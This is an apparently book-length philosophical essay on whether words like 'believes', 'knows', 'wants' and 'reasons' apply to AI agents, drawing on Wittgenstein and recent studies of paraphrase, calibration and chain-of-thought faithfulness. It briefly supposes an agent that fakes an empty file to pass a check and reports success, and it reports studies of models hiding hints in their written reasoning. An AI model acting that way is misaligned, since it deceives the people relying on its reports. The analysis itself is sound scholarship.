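### When a symptom becomes a criterion

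Wittgenstein knew that the line between symptoms and criteria moves. In *Philosophical Investigations*, he remarks that scientists may come to define a phenomenon by something they had only observed to go with it. People first judged temperature, for example, by touch, and trusted thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt. But a metal railing feels colder than the wooden bench next to it, even though a thermometer gives the same reading for both. We now say that the railing only feels colder, because we know from physics that metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does.

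The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that something similar is happening to psychological words in biology. Biologists write that fruit flies decide and that neurons prefer some stimuli to others, and she thinks these statements should be taken literally. One of her cases is a mathematical model that psychologists developed for human decisions. In this model, evidence builds up for one option or the other, with some random variation, until it reaches a threshold, which explains why people take longer over close calls. The model also fits fruit flies, which take longer to tell a stronger smell from a weaker one when the two are close in strength. Figdor concludes that scientists are finding out what deciding is, and that humans no longer set the standard for it.

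*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes how researchers have extended cognitive terms to bees and octopuses, and also to bacteria, plants and slime moulds, which have no neurons.

Hacker would object that a fly can't decide anything because it can't weigh reasons. Figdor can answer that Hacker is holding flies to the old, human standard. The mathematics doesn't settle who is right. The same equation can describe a weight on a spring and the current in an electric circuit. Both literally oscillate, but only the weight bounces. Whether "decides" is more like "oscillates" or "bounces" depends on what else people take the word to imply. For example, if a man says that his daughter has decided to emigrate, his friends may well ask for her reasons, but nobody expects a fly to regret its decision.

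### What each side would have to show

Defenders of probes can't appeal to anything as well established as the model of decision-making, let alone the physics of heat. For a probe to have the authority of a thermometer, its readings would have to agree with what systems say and do in ordinary cases, including cases where the system is wrong. The same probe would have to work for lists of five cities as well as two, and changing the pattern it detects would have to change what the agent does about the file. If the panel disagreed with what the agent said, researchers would need an explanation that led to further predictions. For example, if the panel shows that the agent knows where report.csv is, they might predict that the agent will avoid overwriting the file in its new folder even while it claims that the file is gone.

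Cappelen and Dever would have to test their connections on chatbots one at a time. A system that reliably names the capital of Spain might abandon its answer when a user insists on Barcelona. If it does, the inference from correct answers to knowledge is less secure for that system than for most people.

Followers of Wittgenstein also need to show that "believes" would lose its point if a probe's reading could outweigh everything a system did. They can't establish this just by pointing out that we learned the word from what people say and do, because we learned "hot" by touch, and a thermometer can still correct our hands. But the claim is plausible. We would call a thermometer broken if it showed 30°C while the puddles around it were freezing. Similarly, the panel might correct what the agent says on some occasion, but if it showed that the agent believed report.csv was safe while the agent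 searched every folder for it, asked for a backup, started to rebuild it and did nothing to suggest that it believed the file was safe, the engineer would report a fault in the panel.

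## Do "knows", "wants" and "reasons" raise the same question as "believes"?

The engineer can say, "It thinks the file is gone, but it isn't." If she says "knows" instead of "thinks", she contradicts herself. "Wants" and "reasons" differ from "believes" in other ways. So someone may accept what she says about the agent's beliefs but object when she says that it wants something. Someone else may deny that it has beliefs but allow that it reasons.

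### Knowing and being able

Someone can know something only if it is true. Studying the agent's behaviour and network is therefore not enough to show that it knows where report.csv is; somebody also has to check where the file is.

Being right isn't enough either. Suppose the agent looks in a test copy of the folder by mistake, doesn't find the file, and writes that it's gone. By coincidence, a colleague deleted the real file a minute earlier. The agent is right, but the engineer wouldn't say it knew, because it would have written the same thing if the real file had still been there.

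Wittgenstein remarks in *Philosophical Investigations* that the grammar of "know" is closely related to that of "can" and "is able to". A taxi driver who knows the way to the station can drive there, direct a stranger, and find another route when roadworks block the usual one. Which abilities matter depends on what the person knows. Wittgenstein compares knowing how high Mont Blanc is with knowing how a clarinet sounds. We would be surprised if someone knew the height and couldn't say it, but hardly anyone can say how a clarinet sounds.

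Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by abilities. A system has it if it responds successfully to a wide enough range of requests, with answers that are mostly relevant and roughly true. They contrast this with "worldly knowledge", which relies on a mental model of how things behave. For example, a person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball has some grasp of how objects move, and she would still know this if we called the ball a sphere and the box a cube.

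The wording did affect the answers of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Yildirim and Paul asked it each version of the question ten times. It gave the right answer about the ball and the box every time, but eight times out of ten it rated a cube on a sphere as easier to balance than a sphere on a cube. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works well for common phrases and badly for rare ones. The test used a single pair of questions and a model that is now old. Yildirim and Paul think that worldly knowledge comes in degrees and that a rough model of the world is good enough for most tasks, and they don't conclude that language models have no such knowledge.

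Other cognitive scientists deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports a reply by Goddu and colleagues, who say that the models "don't know anything" and that it is dangerous to suggest otherwise, because people will misjudge what the technology can do. A follower of Wittgenstein might object instead that, if ordinary knowing is already close to being able, calling a model's knowledge "instrumental" doesn't tell us how it differs from ours. Saying which abilities are missing is more informative. GPT-4, for example, lacked the ability to give the same answer when the words change, which we expect of anybody who knows about balls and boxes.

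### Containing knowledge and encoding it

Shanahan suggests more cautious verbs in *Talking about Large Language Models*. He has no objection to saying that a bare model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, since we say the same of an encyclopedia. But someone who said that Wikipedia *knew* that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be using a figure of speech, because the encyclopedia does nothing with its article on Burundi until somebody reads it.

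The comparison with an encyclopedia works less well for a chat system, which answers questions, including many that nobody has written an article about. It can also mislead people about the bare model, whose output may depend on how a question is worded, whereas an encyclopedia's article on Burundi stays the same. "Contains knowledge" credits the model with fewer abilities than "knows" does, but it suggests that there is an entry anyone can look up.

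"Encodes" implies even less. A tree's rings encode its age, and a forester can count them, but the tree doesn't use the information. Freire and colleagues point out that researchers may be able to decode information from a model's internal states even though the model doesn't use it in any robust way. So a model can encode the location of a file without knowing where the file is.

### The same question in other words

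*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. The researchers had a language model reword questions from four collections, then discarded any version that failed automatic checks for whether the meaning had stayed the same. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that both versions meant the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers also turned off the randomness in how the answering model chose its words, so that any difference in its answers came from the wording of the question.

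One of the 13 models was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. On a collection of short factual questions, it got 38.3 per cent right in their original wording and 38.4 per cent right when scored by its most common result across all the wordings of each question. For 29.7 per cent of the questions, the result changed with the wording, so that the model might answer one version correctly and get another wrong or decline to answer it, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the overall score. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found something similar with other models, which gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 per cent of questions.

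Faghih and colleagues tested none of today's strongest models. They found that larger models were steadier, as were models that wrote out their reasoning first, so newer models may well do better.

Does a model know the answer to a question if it answers one wording correctly and another wrongly? Faghih and colleagues count a single correct answer as a sign of "latent" knowledge, and call the knowledge reliable only if the model gets every wording right. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also suggests that such a model may have the knowledge but be unable to give it consistently. It uses consistency as a practical signal because it is hard to determine directly whether a model "knows" a fact.

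We can say that a person knows something even when they fail to recall it. A man who can't think of his neighbour's name at a party, and remembers it on the way home, knew it all along. But we don't say that a pupil knew the date of a battle because one of her five guesses was right. The man recognises the name when it comes to him, and would have rejected other names, whereas the pupil can't tell which of her guesses is right.

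Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question for themselves before answering it. GPT-4.1's share of correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent, and its share of wrong answers hardly changed. A much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, went from 2.7 to 4.0 per cent correct, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3 to 76.3 per cent because it declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 may have recovered a little knowledge, like the man on his way home, while the smaller model seems mostly to have guessed more.

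### Trying to get

Elizabeth Anscombe, Wittgenstein's pupil and translator, writes in *Intention* (1957), "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." A baby shows this sign when she crawls after a rattle that has rolled away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anscombe's remark to introduce the action-based theory of desire, which it describes as the most widely held. According to this theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some. She may also enjoy the thought of tea or keep returning to it, but these are only usual effects of wanting it.

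The coding agent certainly seems to try to find report.csv. If the file isn't in one folder, the agent looks in the others and then in the backups, and it stops once it finds the file. A thermostat is less flexible. If someone opens a window, it can only keep the heating on, and can't look for another way to warm the room. Chalmers thinks that a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, though it may not have a desire in the ordinary sense. He finds "goal" less controversial than "desire" for AI systems too, because people don't usually assume that only something with a mind can have a goal.

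Anscombe would not have accepted the agent's search as a sign of wanting. In the same passage, she says that only creatures with sensation can try to get something in her sense, because they must be able to perceive what they are after. She treats this as obvious and doesn't argue for it at length. Applying her remark to software requires dropping this restriction, so anyone who does so can't claim her support.

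What the agent is trying to get is a further question. Bertrand Russell suggested that the object of a desire is whatever ends the desire. Wittgenstein objected that if a man wants an apple and loses his appetite because someone punches him in the stomach, it doesn't follow that he wanted the punch. Similarly, the agent stops searching when its session runs out of time, but it wasn't searching for the end of the session.

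We can learn more about the agent's goal from what it accepts as success. Suppose an automatic check tests only whether the folder contains a file called report.csv. If the agent creates an empty file with that name and reports that the job is done, it was trying to pass the check, whereas if it finds such a file and keeps looking, it was trying to get the data. So the engineer can find out what her agent is trying to get, which may not be what she asked for.

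### What does it lack if it fails?

A wish is satisfied if what was wished for happens, much as an order is satisfied when somebody carries it out. Wittgenstein points out that the person who made the wish may still not be satisfied. Someone can get the job they longed for and hate it, for example. The agent's search for the file can succeed or fail, as an order can, but it is harder to say what would distinguish an agent that was pleased with the result from one that was disappointed.

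It is even harder to say what the agent lacks if it fails. A thirsty woman who can't get water is worse off. If the agent doesn't find report.csv, the engineer is without her stock list, but the agent doesn't seem to lack anything. When we say that people and animals want something, they often both need it and try to get it. The agent tries to find the file but doesn't seem to need it. A houseplant needs water and withers without it, but it doesn't try one way of getting water after another.

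This doesn't rule out wanting, because people also try to get things that they would be no worse off without. Anscombe gives the example of a person who stands on her toes to see whether she can reach a spot on the wall. But she thinks such cases are unlike wanting something for a reason, where we can ask, "What do you want that for?" Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* explains her view that these questions have to end with something the person sees as desirable. For example, a farmer goes to market to buy a Jersey cow, which he wants because any farm like his could do with one. It would be silly to ask him why he wants something he could do with. *On Desiring the Desirable* (Bond 1981) quotes Anscombe as saying that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good".

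We can ask the same questions about the agent. It wants the file to update the stock totals, and it wants to update the totals because the engineer told it to. If we ask what is good about up-to-date totals, the answer is about her business. A human assistant might also say that he is only doing what she told him to, but if we asked him why he does what she tells him, he might mention his wages or the pleasure of useful work.

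Gosling doubts that someone who wants something must always be able to say what for. He imagines looking round a foreign town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. Asked what he wants breakfast for, he may have no answer, since he has always had it and never thought about why. Yet he has worked out how to get it and is acting on that. Gosling allows that this isn't a prime example of rationality, but it would be odd to deny that he wants breakfast. So the engineer can say "It wants the original file, not a copy" even if there is soon no further answer to what the agent wants it for. Her colleague can tell from her remark what the agent will keep looking for and what it will reject. If she said that the agent wanted a holiday, he wouldn't know what to look for.

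### Reasoning without knowing what a squirgle is

The verb "reason" can describe an activity or an ability. A phone call can interrupt a detective's reasoning, and she can resume it later, but nothing can interrupt her in the middle of believing that the butler did it. A ten-year-old who can reason about fractions still has that ability while she is asleep.

Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether language models reason than whether they have beliefs. This is because logic is neutral about content, he explains in *Talking about Large Language Models*. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle may be. Shanahan's main objection to saying that BOT had beliefs was that it couldn't compare its words with the world. That objection doesn't apply to this kind of reasoning, because nobody needs to examine a squirgle to draw the conclusion.

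However, much of our reasoning isn't like this. The agent's conclusion that someone had deleted report.csv is a guess at the best explanation of the folder listing, not a logical consequence of it, and how good the guess is depends on what people usually do with files. So it is easier to grant that a language model reasons about squirgles than about the missing file, where it matters again whether the system can check.

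Shanahan also asks for more than correct conclusions. He calls a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, faithful to logic because the steps that produce each new sentence match the steps by which it follows from the premises. In 2022 he thought that a language model that argued correctly was mimicking arguments in its training data or in the user's request, and that we could fully trust its arguments only if we built it into a program that enforced the logical steps or found a mechanism inside it that did the same.

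This seems too strict as a condition for reasoning, though it makes sense as a condition for complete trust, which is how Shanahan mostly presents it. People who commit fallacies are still reasoning, though badly. We also say the detective is reasoning without looking inside her brain for a process that matches her argument about the butler. Freire and colleagues cite studies in which models' reasoning was less robust than people's and carried over less well to new problems. If that is still so, models are worse at reasoning in those respects, but this doesn't show that they don't reason.

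But we do care how someone arrived at a conclusion. Wittgenstein says in the *Blue Book* that to give a reason is to show a way that leads to what one did or said. This may be the way one actually went, or another that leads to the same place by accepted rules. A girl who copies an answer from her neighbour and then writes out a correct proof has shown a way to the answer, but she didn't get there by it, though she may be quite capable of reasoning about triangles.

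### Do the written steps lead to the answer?

Many language models now write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether a model is like the girl by adding a hint to the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their steps. Models trained to reason in writing may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than ordinary models, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

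Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model's answer is already settled. They used two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and multiple-choice questions of two kinds. Some mostly required a model to recall facts, and others were graduate-level science problems that took several steps. At each stage of the written reasoning, Boppana and colleagues tried to find out the final answer in three ways:

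- They trained a probe to predict it from the network's activity.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model choose at once.
- They had another language model read the steps so far and say whether these had reached an answer.

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced choice usually gave the final answer almost from the start, long before someone reading the steps could have known it. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They scored it by comparing how the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the text. A score near zero means the two rose together. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the harder questions may have been performative too.

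The steps a model writes on easy questions need not be deceptive. A teacher who works through a sum on the board already knows the answer, and she isn't deceiving anyone. But she didn't find the answer by working through the sum, and a model that can give its answer at the outset didn't find it by writing the steps. We don't reason our way to an answer either when someone asks us for the capital of France. On harder questions, the model does seem to use the steps to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions other research from 2025 that supports this, which found that a model's steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to succeed.

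Models also write things like "Wait, that can't be right." Boppana and colleagues found such reversals almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the answer the model was heading for, which is some evidence that they aren't just imitation. But the researchers couldn't establish that the reversal in the text and the change inside the model happened at the same moment.

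So we can ask whether the model reached a particular answer by the reasoning it wrote down, and the result varies from question to question. We couldn't do this if "reasons" made no sense when applied to a model. The evidence is limited, because a probe on multiple-choice questions only has to distinguish four options, and a coding agent's work is much more open-ended. The engineer can test whether her agent's explanation is the real one by changing the listing it relied on and seeing whether its conclusion changes too.

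### The dog and the day after tomorrow

Wittgenstein says that a dog can believe its master is at the door, and asks whether it can also believe he will come the day after tomorrow. The dog can show the first belief by running to the door and wagging its tail when it hears a key in the lock, but nothing it could do today would show that it expected him in two days rather than three. Wittgenstein makes this remark while discussing hope, which he says is possible only for those who have mastered a language.

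Unlike the dog, the engineer's agent can write that the new stock figures will arrive on Thursday, schedule a task for Thursday morning, and report a problem if they don't come. This gives the sentence "It expects the figures on Thursday" a clear use. The agent can be wrong about the day, and the engineer can correct it.

We say more about the agent if we say it hopes the figures will come on Thursday. Two people may agree on how likely Australia is to win a cricket match, while one hopes for it and the other fears it. They differ in what they want and in how much it matters to them. The agent may have a task it can finish only if the figures arrive, so there is something it is trying to do. But it won't be relieved when they come, and it has nothing to dread if they don't. It has the language that Wittgenstein thought hope required, but it lacks most of what the dog shows when it hears the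 key.

The table sets out what each verb requires and how far an agent of the engineer's kind meets it.

| Verb | What it requires | What current systems show |
|---|---|---|
| believes | Grounds, possible error and correction, and an effect on action | Agents show all of these for matters that they can check, such as where a file is |
| knows | Truth that isn't due to luck, and the abilities that go with the particular knowledge | Many correct answers, some of which change when the question is reworded |
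| wants | Trying to get something; usually also a need, or something seen as good | Persistent trying, with no clear need and no purpose beyond the user's |
| reasons | Going from grounds to a conclusion, well or badly | Written steps that seem to matter on hard questions and often come after the answer is settled on easy ones |
| expects | Being ready for something, and being able to tell whether it has happened | Agents can prepare for a dated event and respond if it doesn't occur |
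| hopes | Uncertainty, a language, and an outcome that matters to the one who hopes | Language and uncertainty, but little to show that the outcome matters to the agent |

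## What does a model's own "I believe" amount to?

So far the engineer has said what her agent thinks, but the agent also writes things like "I think report.csv has been deleted." When people say this, they are usually talking about the file, not about themselves. Some people would treat the agent's sentence as the best evidence of what it thinks, and others would dismiss it because they think software can't look into its own mind. Both assume that the agent is reporting on itself.

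### The fire in the next room

After Moore presented his paradox to a philosophy club in Cambridge in 1944, Wittgenstein wrote him a letter. McGinn (2011) quotes an example from it in *Wittgenstein and Moore's Paradox*. Someone asks whether there is a fire in the next room, and a man answers, "I believe there is." The questioner can't complain, "I asked about the fire, not about your state of mind." The man has told him about the fire, only more cautiously than if he had said "Yes, there is."

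Freitag, in *Wittgenstein on "I believe"*, explains how "I believe there's a fire" can be about the fire even though it mentions the speaker. He compares it with "I intend to come to your party." A guest who says this expresses an intention, and the host will normally take it as a promise, though a weak one, since the guest can add "but I can't promise." In the same way, "I believe there's a fire" expresses the belief that there is a fire. Someone who asked about a fire will take it as a claim about the fire, but the speaker avoids some of the responsibility he would have if he had simply said "There's a fire." Freitag allows for exceptions, such as a man on a psychologist's couch who says "I believe that everybody is laughing at me" to describe himself, and who can add that of course they aren't.

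Wittgenstein imagines a verb that means "to believe falsely", which we can call "to misbelieve". A husband could say that his wife misbelieves it will rain, and the next day she could say that she misbelieved it. But she couldn't say "I misbelieve it will rain", because calling the belief false would mean she had already given it up. Wittgenstein concludes that the verb would have no meaningful first person in the present tense. "See" is different, because she can look at an optical illusion, say that she sees two lines of unequal length, and add that they are really equal. If "I believe" described something inside her that showed her the weather, as a photograph might, she could distrust it in the same way.

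### Where the absurdity lies

Moore's paradox is that nobody can sensibly say "It's raining, but I don't believe it", even when both halves are true. Moore thought that someone who asserts that it's raining implies, but doesn't assert, that he believes it. Wittgenstein disliked that Moore called the absurdity psychological. Held reads Wittgenstein as saying that such sentences show something about the logic of assertion. Freitag suggests that someone who says "It's raining, but I believe it isn't" expresses two beliefs that contradict each other.

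These explanations differ on how assertion and belief are connected, but in all of them the problem comes from what the speaker does with the words. If a pupil reads "It's raining" aloud from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that", nobody is puzzled, because she hasn't asserted that it's raining.

### Moore's paradox in language models

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether language models notice this difference. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings:

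- "but I don't believe that", which makes it a case of Moore's paradox
- "but that's okay", which makes sense
- "but it isn't", which is a plain contradiction

They told the models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted the sensible sentence most often, Moore's sentence less often, and the contradiction least often. People rank the sentences in the same order. Haiku was the only model that departed from this order, and it did so only when it reasoned in writing first.

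The models might have memorised that sentences with this ending are bad, so Zheng and colleagues reworded the ending or put other material before it. No family of models accepted the new versions more often than the original, though a few individual models did. The researchers then kept the sentence the same but had Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet. Acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing and by 40 when they didn't, compared with only 6 and 15 points for the sensible sentence. Acceptance also changed little for "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half wasn't on the worksheet, falling by 4 points with written reasoning and rising by 10 without it.

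So the models mostly respond to whether Robin is asserting something. Zheng and colleagues then asked whether they do so by thinking about what she believes. On one theory of conversation, a listener who hears a sentence *u* works out the speaker's situation *s* by asking when a speaker would say such a thing:

L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · S(*u* | *s*)

Here P(*s*) is how likely the situation was beforehand, S(*u* | *s*) is how likely a speaker in that situation is to say the sentence, and L(*s* | *u*) is how likely the listener should think the situation is after hearing it. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, what she believed and what she was doing with her words. They had each model rate how likely she was to say various sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model each sentence and had it rate how likely she was to be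 in each situation. A model that reasons as the theory says should rule out any situation in which, by its own ratings, Robin wouldn't say the sentence.

The models often interpreted a sentence in ways that conflicted with their own predictions about when someone would say it. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is so, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. She might, for example, have read the safety report on a glass walkway and still not believe it will hold her. Haiku, the Gemma models and all but the smallest Qwen model predicted that she wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when they were given that sentence, they counted this as a situation she might be in. Depending on the family, models made this kind of mistake in 2 to 34 per cent of the situations they should have ruled out. When they reasoned in writing, the figure rose to between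 27 and 58 per cent.

The written reasoning suggests another explanation. When the models had no context for Moore's sentence, they rejected it in 70 per cent of their reasoning by citing a rule, either naming Moore's paradox or stating that a sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. They don't claim to have found the mechanism, because written reasoning may not match what a network computes. They tested only English sentences that followed a pattern, and note that larger proprietary models may differ.

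In all these tasks, the models judge and predict what Robin says, but never assert anything about the gate themselves. Someone may know a rule about other people's speech and break it in her own, and most people follow this rule without being able to state it. Zheng and colleagues also didn't have people do both sets of ratings, so we don't know how consistent people would be. The engineer can learn more about her agent from its log. If the agent writes "I believe report.csv has been deleted" and then opens report.csv, it has failed to follow the rule, even if it can explain Moore's paradox well.

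### What "I think" tells a listener

When a colleague tells the engineer "I think the file's gone", he warns her not to rely too much on what he says, and he will be less to blame if he is wrong. The agent bears little responsibility for its mistakes anyway, so its "I think" is useful to her mainly as a warning. The warning works only if the agent is wrong more often when it writes "I think" than when it doesn't.

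A model may not use "I believe" exactly as people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out that earlier studies found models bad at putting their confidence into words, but judged them by what the words mean to people. It instead uses 11 sets of questions to calculate how confident each of 13 models is when it uses a phrase such as "I think". A friend who says "definitely" when he means "probably" doesn't mislead people who know him, as long as he does it on every subject.

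A model's confidence is easier to check when the model states it as a number than when it uses a phrase such as "I believe". In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times and asked them to state their confidence in each answer. Some questions were calculations or puzzles about moving objects, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter of the questions were impossible to answer without inside knowledge, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

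The researchers used the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. With four options, guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent confidence would average 0.1875.

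Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

That last result is less damning than it sounds, because the score depends on how much the model knows as well as on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model has a chance *q* of being right and gives a confidence *p*, its expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only (*p* − *q*)² measures misplaced confidence. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent as its confidence would score 0.24, worse than the guesser, although its confidence is exactly right. But *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 0.25, so some of Flash-Lite's 0.367 must come from misplaced confidence. Nearly all its answers came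 with a confidence near 25 per cent or above 80 per cent.

Stated confidence is therefore quite reliable in some models and very unreliable in others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add that the numbers may partly reflect how they worded the request. A model that gives reliable numbers when asked may still use "I think" in its ordinary replies for no particular reason.

### Training an avowal

Language models first learn "I think" from text that people wrote. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research finding that models' stated confidence imitated the way people write and didn't reflect how uncertain the answers were. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence that later training on human preferences also distorts a model's probability estimates.

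Developers can train a model's stated confidence directly. *ConfTuner* (2025) does this with a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score is one such rule, because its expected penalty grows with the squared gap between the stated confidence and the true chance. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports the effect of training a small model, Llama-3-8B, to match its confidence to its accuracy. Its stated confidence fell from 86.9 to 40.3 per cent, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. Its confidence fell most where it was wrong, which suggests that it learned to put into words information about its own uncertainty that the network already contained.

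Training a model to write "I think" doesn't by itself prevent the words from expressing something of the model's own, since children learn these words through training too. If training ruled out avowals, people couldn't avow beliefs either. For example, a girl says that her shoes are in the hall, and her father asks, "Do you know that, or do you just think so?" After enough of these exchanges, she says "I think" when she hasn't looked. In *Philosophy of Psychology*, while discussing how people describe what they see, Wittgenstein says that the simple language game children are taught "needs no justification".

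What the training connects the words to matters more. The girl goes to the hall when she wants her shoes. McGinn stresses that people learn to say "I believe" as they learn to make judgements and draw conclusions from them. If her father had taught her to begin every remark with "I think" because it sounds polite, he would learn nothing about the shoes from the phrase. The same is true of a model that hedges because its raters liked a modest tone. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, learned to state low confidence where it tends to be wrong.

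An avowal also can't rest on self-observation. Suppose a chat system answers a question twenty times without showing the user, finds that fourteen of the answers agree, and writes "I'm 70 per cent sure." It has found out what it believes as a stranger would, and it might as well have written "I seem to believe". Wittgenstein notes that people say "seems to believe" of others but not of themselves. The engineer's agent is closer to a person when it reads the folder listing, writes "I think report.csv has been deleted" and starts to rebuild the file, because it writes this without first studying its own behaviour, and its actions fit what it writes.

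### Can a chat system assert anything?

A chat system can hesitantly assert that a file has been deleted only if it can assert things at all. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, argue that we should take seriously the idea that chatbots assert things. We expect a person who makes a claim to defend it with reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and take it back if it proves unsupported. Chatbots, unlike clocks or recorded messages, do all of this impressively, though imperfectly. People also complain that a chatbot has "hallucinated" when it presents a falsehood as fact, but not when the same sentence appears in a story they asked for, so they already distinguish its claims from the fiction it writes on request.

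Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day models can't assert. To assert something in the full sense is to give others knowledge by cooperating with them. Such cooperation requires a kind of respect, which Almotahari defines as a disposition to weigh what the other person wants from the conversation and act accordingly. In a joint activity, we owe respect to anyone who shows it to us. But we owe language models no such respect, so they can't be showing it to us, and therefore don't cooperate or assert. We may still learn things from a model, but perhaps only as we learn the time from a reliable clock. Almotahari grants that this use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology.

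The argument can also be reversed. If the engineer wants to open report.csv and asks where it is, the agent tells her its location, not its size. Someone who counts this as cooperation can conclude that we don't owe respect to everything that cooperates with us. Almotahari could reply that the agent doesn't care about getting things right for her. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on this claim, and the point about what we owe would add little.

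Suppose a chat system tells an engineer, "The file has been deleted, but as an AI I don't have beliefs." She would go and look for a backup, and she wouldn't find the sentence absurd, even though it looks like Moore's paradox. If the system wrote, "The file has been deleted, but I don't believe it has", she would ask whether it had been deleted. The remark about AI doesn't weaken the claim about the file the way a person's "I don't believe it" would. It concerns whether "believe" applies to software, and developers can't settle that by training a system to answer either way.

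Williams and Bayne take a position between the two sides. Asked what she did today, a toddler may answer "Zoo!" She has told her family something, though she may only partly understand her words and has little idea of her reputation for accuracy. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and think chatbots do something similar, with different strengths and weaknesses. A toddler who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur can learn from being corrected, and in time she will make assertions like everybody else. The engineer's agent accepts a correction at least as readily, but may repeat the claim just as confidently in a new session on Monday.

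## How do people use these words of AI, and what wording should they choose?

Dennett complained that Bennett and Hacker laid down what people can sensibly say without checking what people actually say. Researchers have now checked some of this for AI, by counting psychological words in news stories and scientific papers and by testing whether such words change readers' opinions. As the example of "flu" showed, a count can't establish that a common way of talking is legitimate. But a study can disprove the claim that people constantly talk about AI as if it were a person, or the claim that this talk misleads them.

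### What writers say about AI

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University searched news writing from around the world for mental verbs, such as "knows" and "learns", paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". News From The States reports that they were surprised to find that journalists didn't typically describe AI in human terms. According to Tim Sandle in Digital Journal, "needs" was paired with "AI" 661 times, and "knows" was the verb most often paired with "ChatGPT".

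Even these counts may include sentences that don't describe a mind. "AI needs a lot of electricity" describes a physical requirement, just as "The car needs petrol" does. Mackiewicz and Aune found that even "learns", read in context, didn't always treat the technology like a person. We would expect this if "learn" has become a technical term that a statistician could replace with "fit".

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, look at whole sentences instead of particular verbs. They take a sentence about a model or system, blank out the words for it, and have a language model called RoBERTa estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. If "he" or "she" fits well, the rest of the sentence treats the thing like a person. The score is

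*A* = log(*P*(human pronouns) / *P*(non-human pronouns))

A score of 0 means that human and nonhuman pronouns are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as a nonhuman one. The average score in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, which means that a pronoun such as "it" was about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

Cheng and colleagues scored the abstracts of about 600,000 papers in computer science and statistics, another 55,000 in computational linguistics, and nearly 14,000 headlines and opening lines from news stories about such research. Scores in the papers rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than the rest. The news stories scored higher than the papers, but their scores did not rise significantly. The higher news scores are compatible with Mackiewicz and Aune's findings, because news stories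 can contain more human terms than abstracts do and still not contain many.

One high-scoring sentence says that large language models "don't actually think". It scores high because someone could say the same of a person, and the score doesn't depend on whether the writer is attributing thought to the models or denying it. So a rising score doesn't show that more researchers believe software has a mind.

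After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" became markedly more common in news writing, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Journalists may have come to think of AI differently, or they may have used these phrases more only because they could now ask a program a question and print the answer.

### Do they mean it literally?

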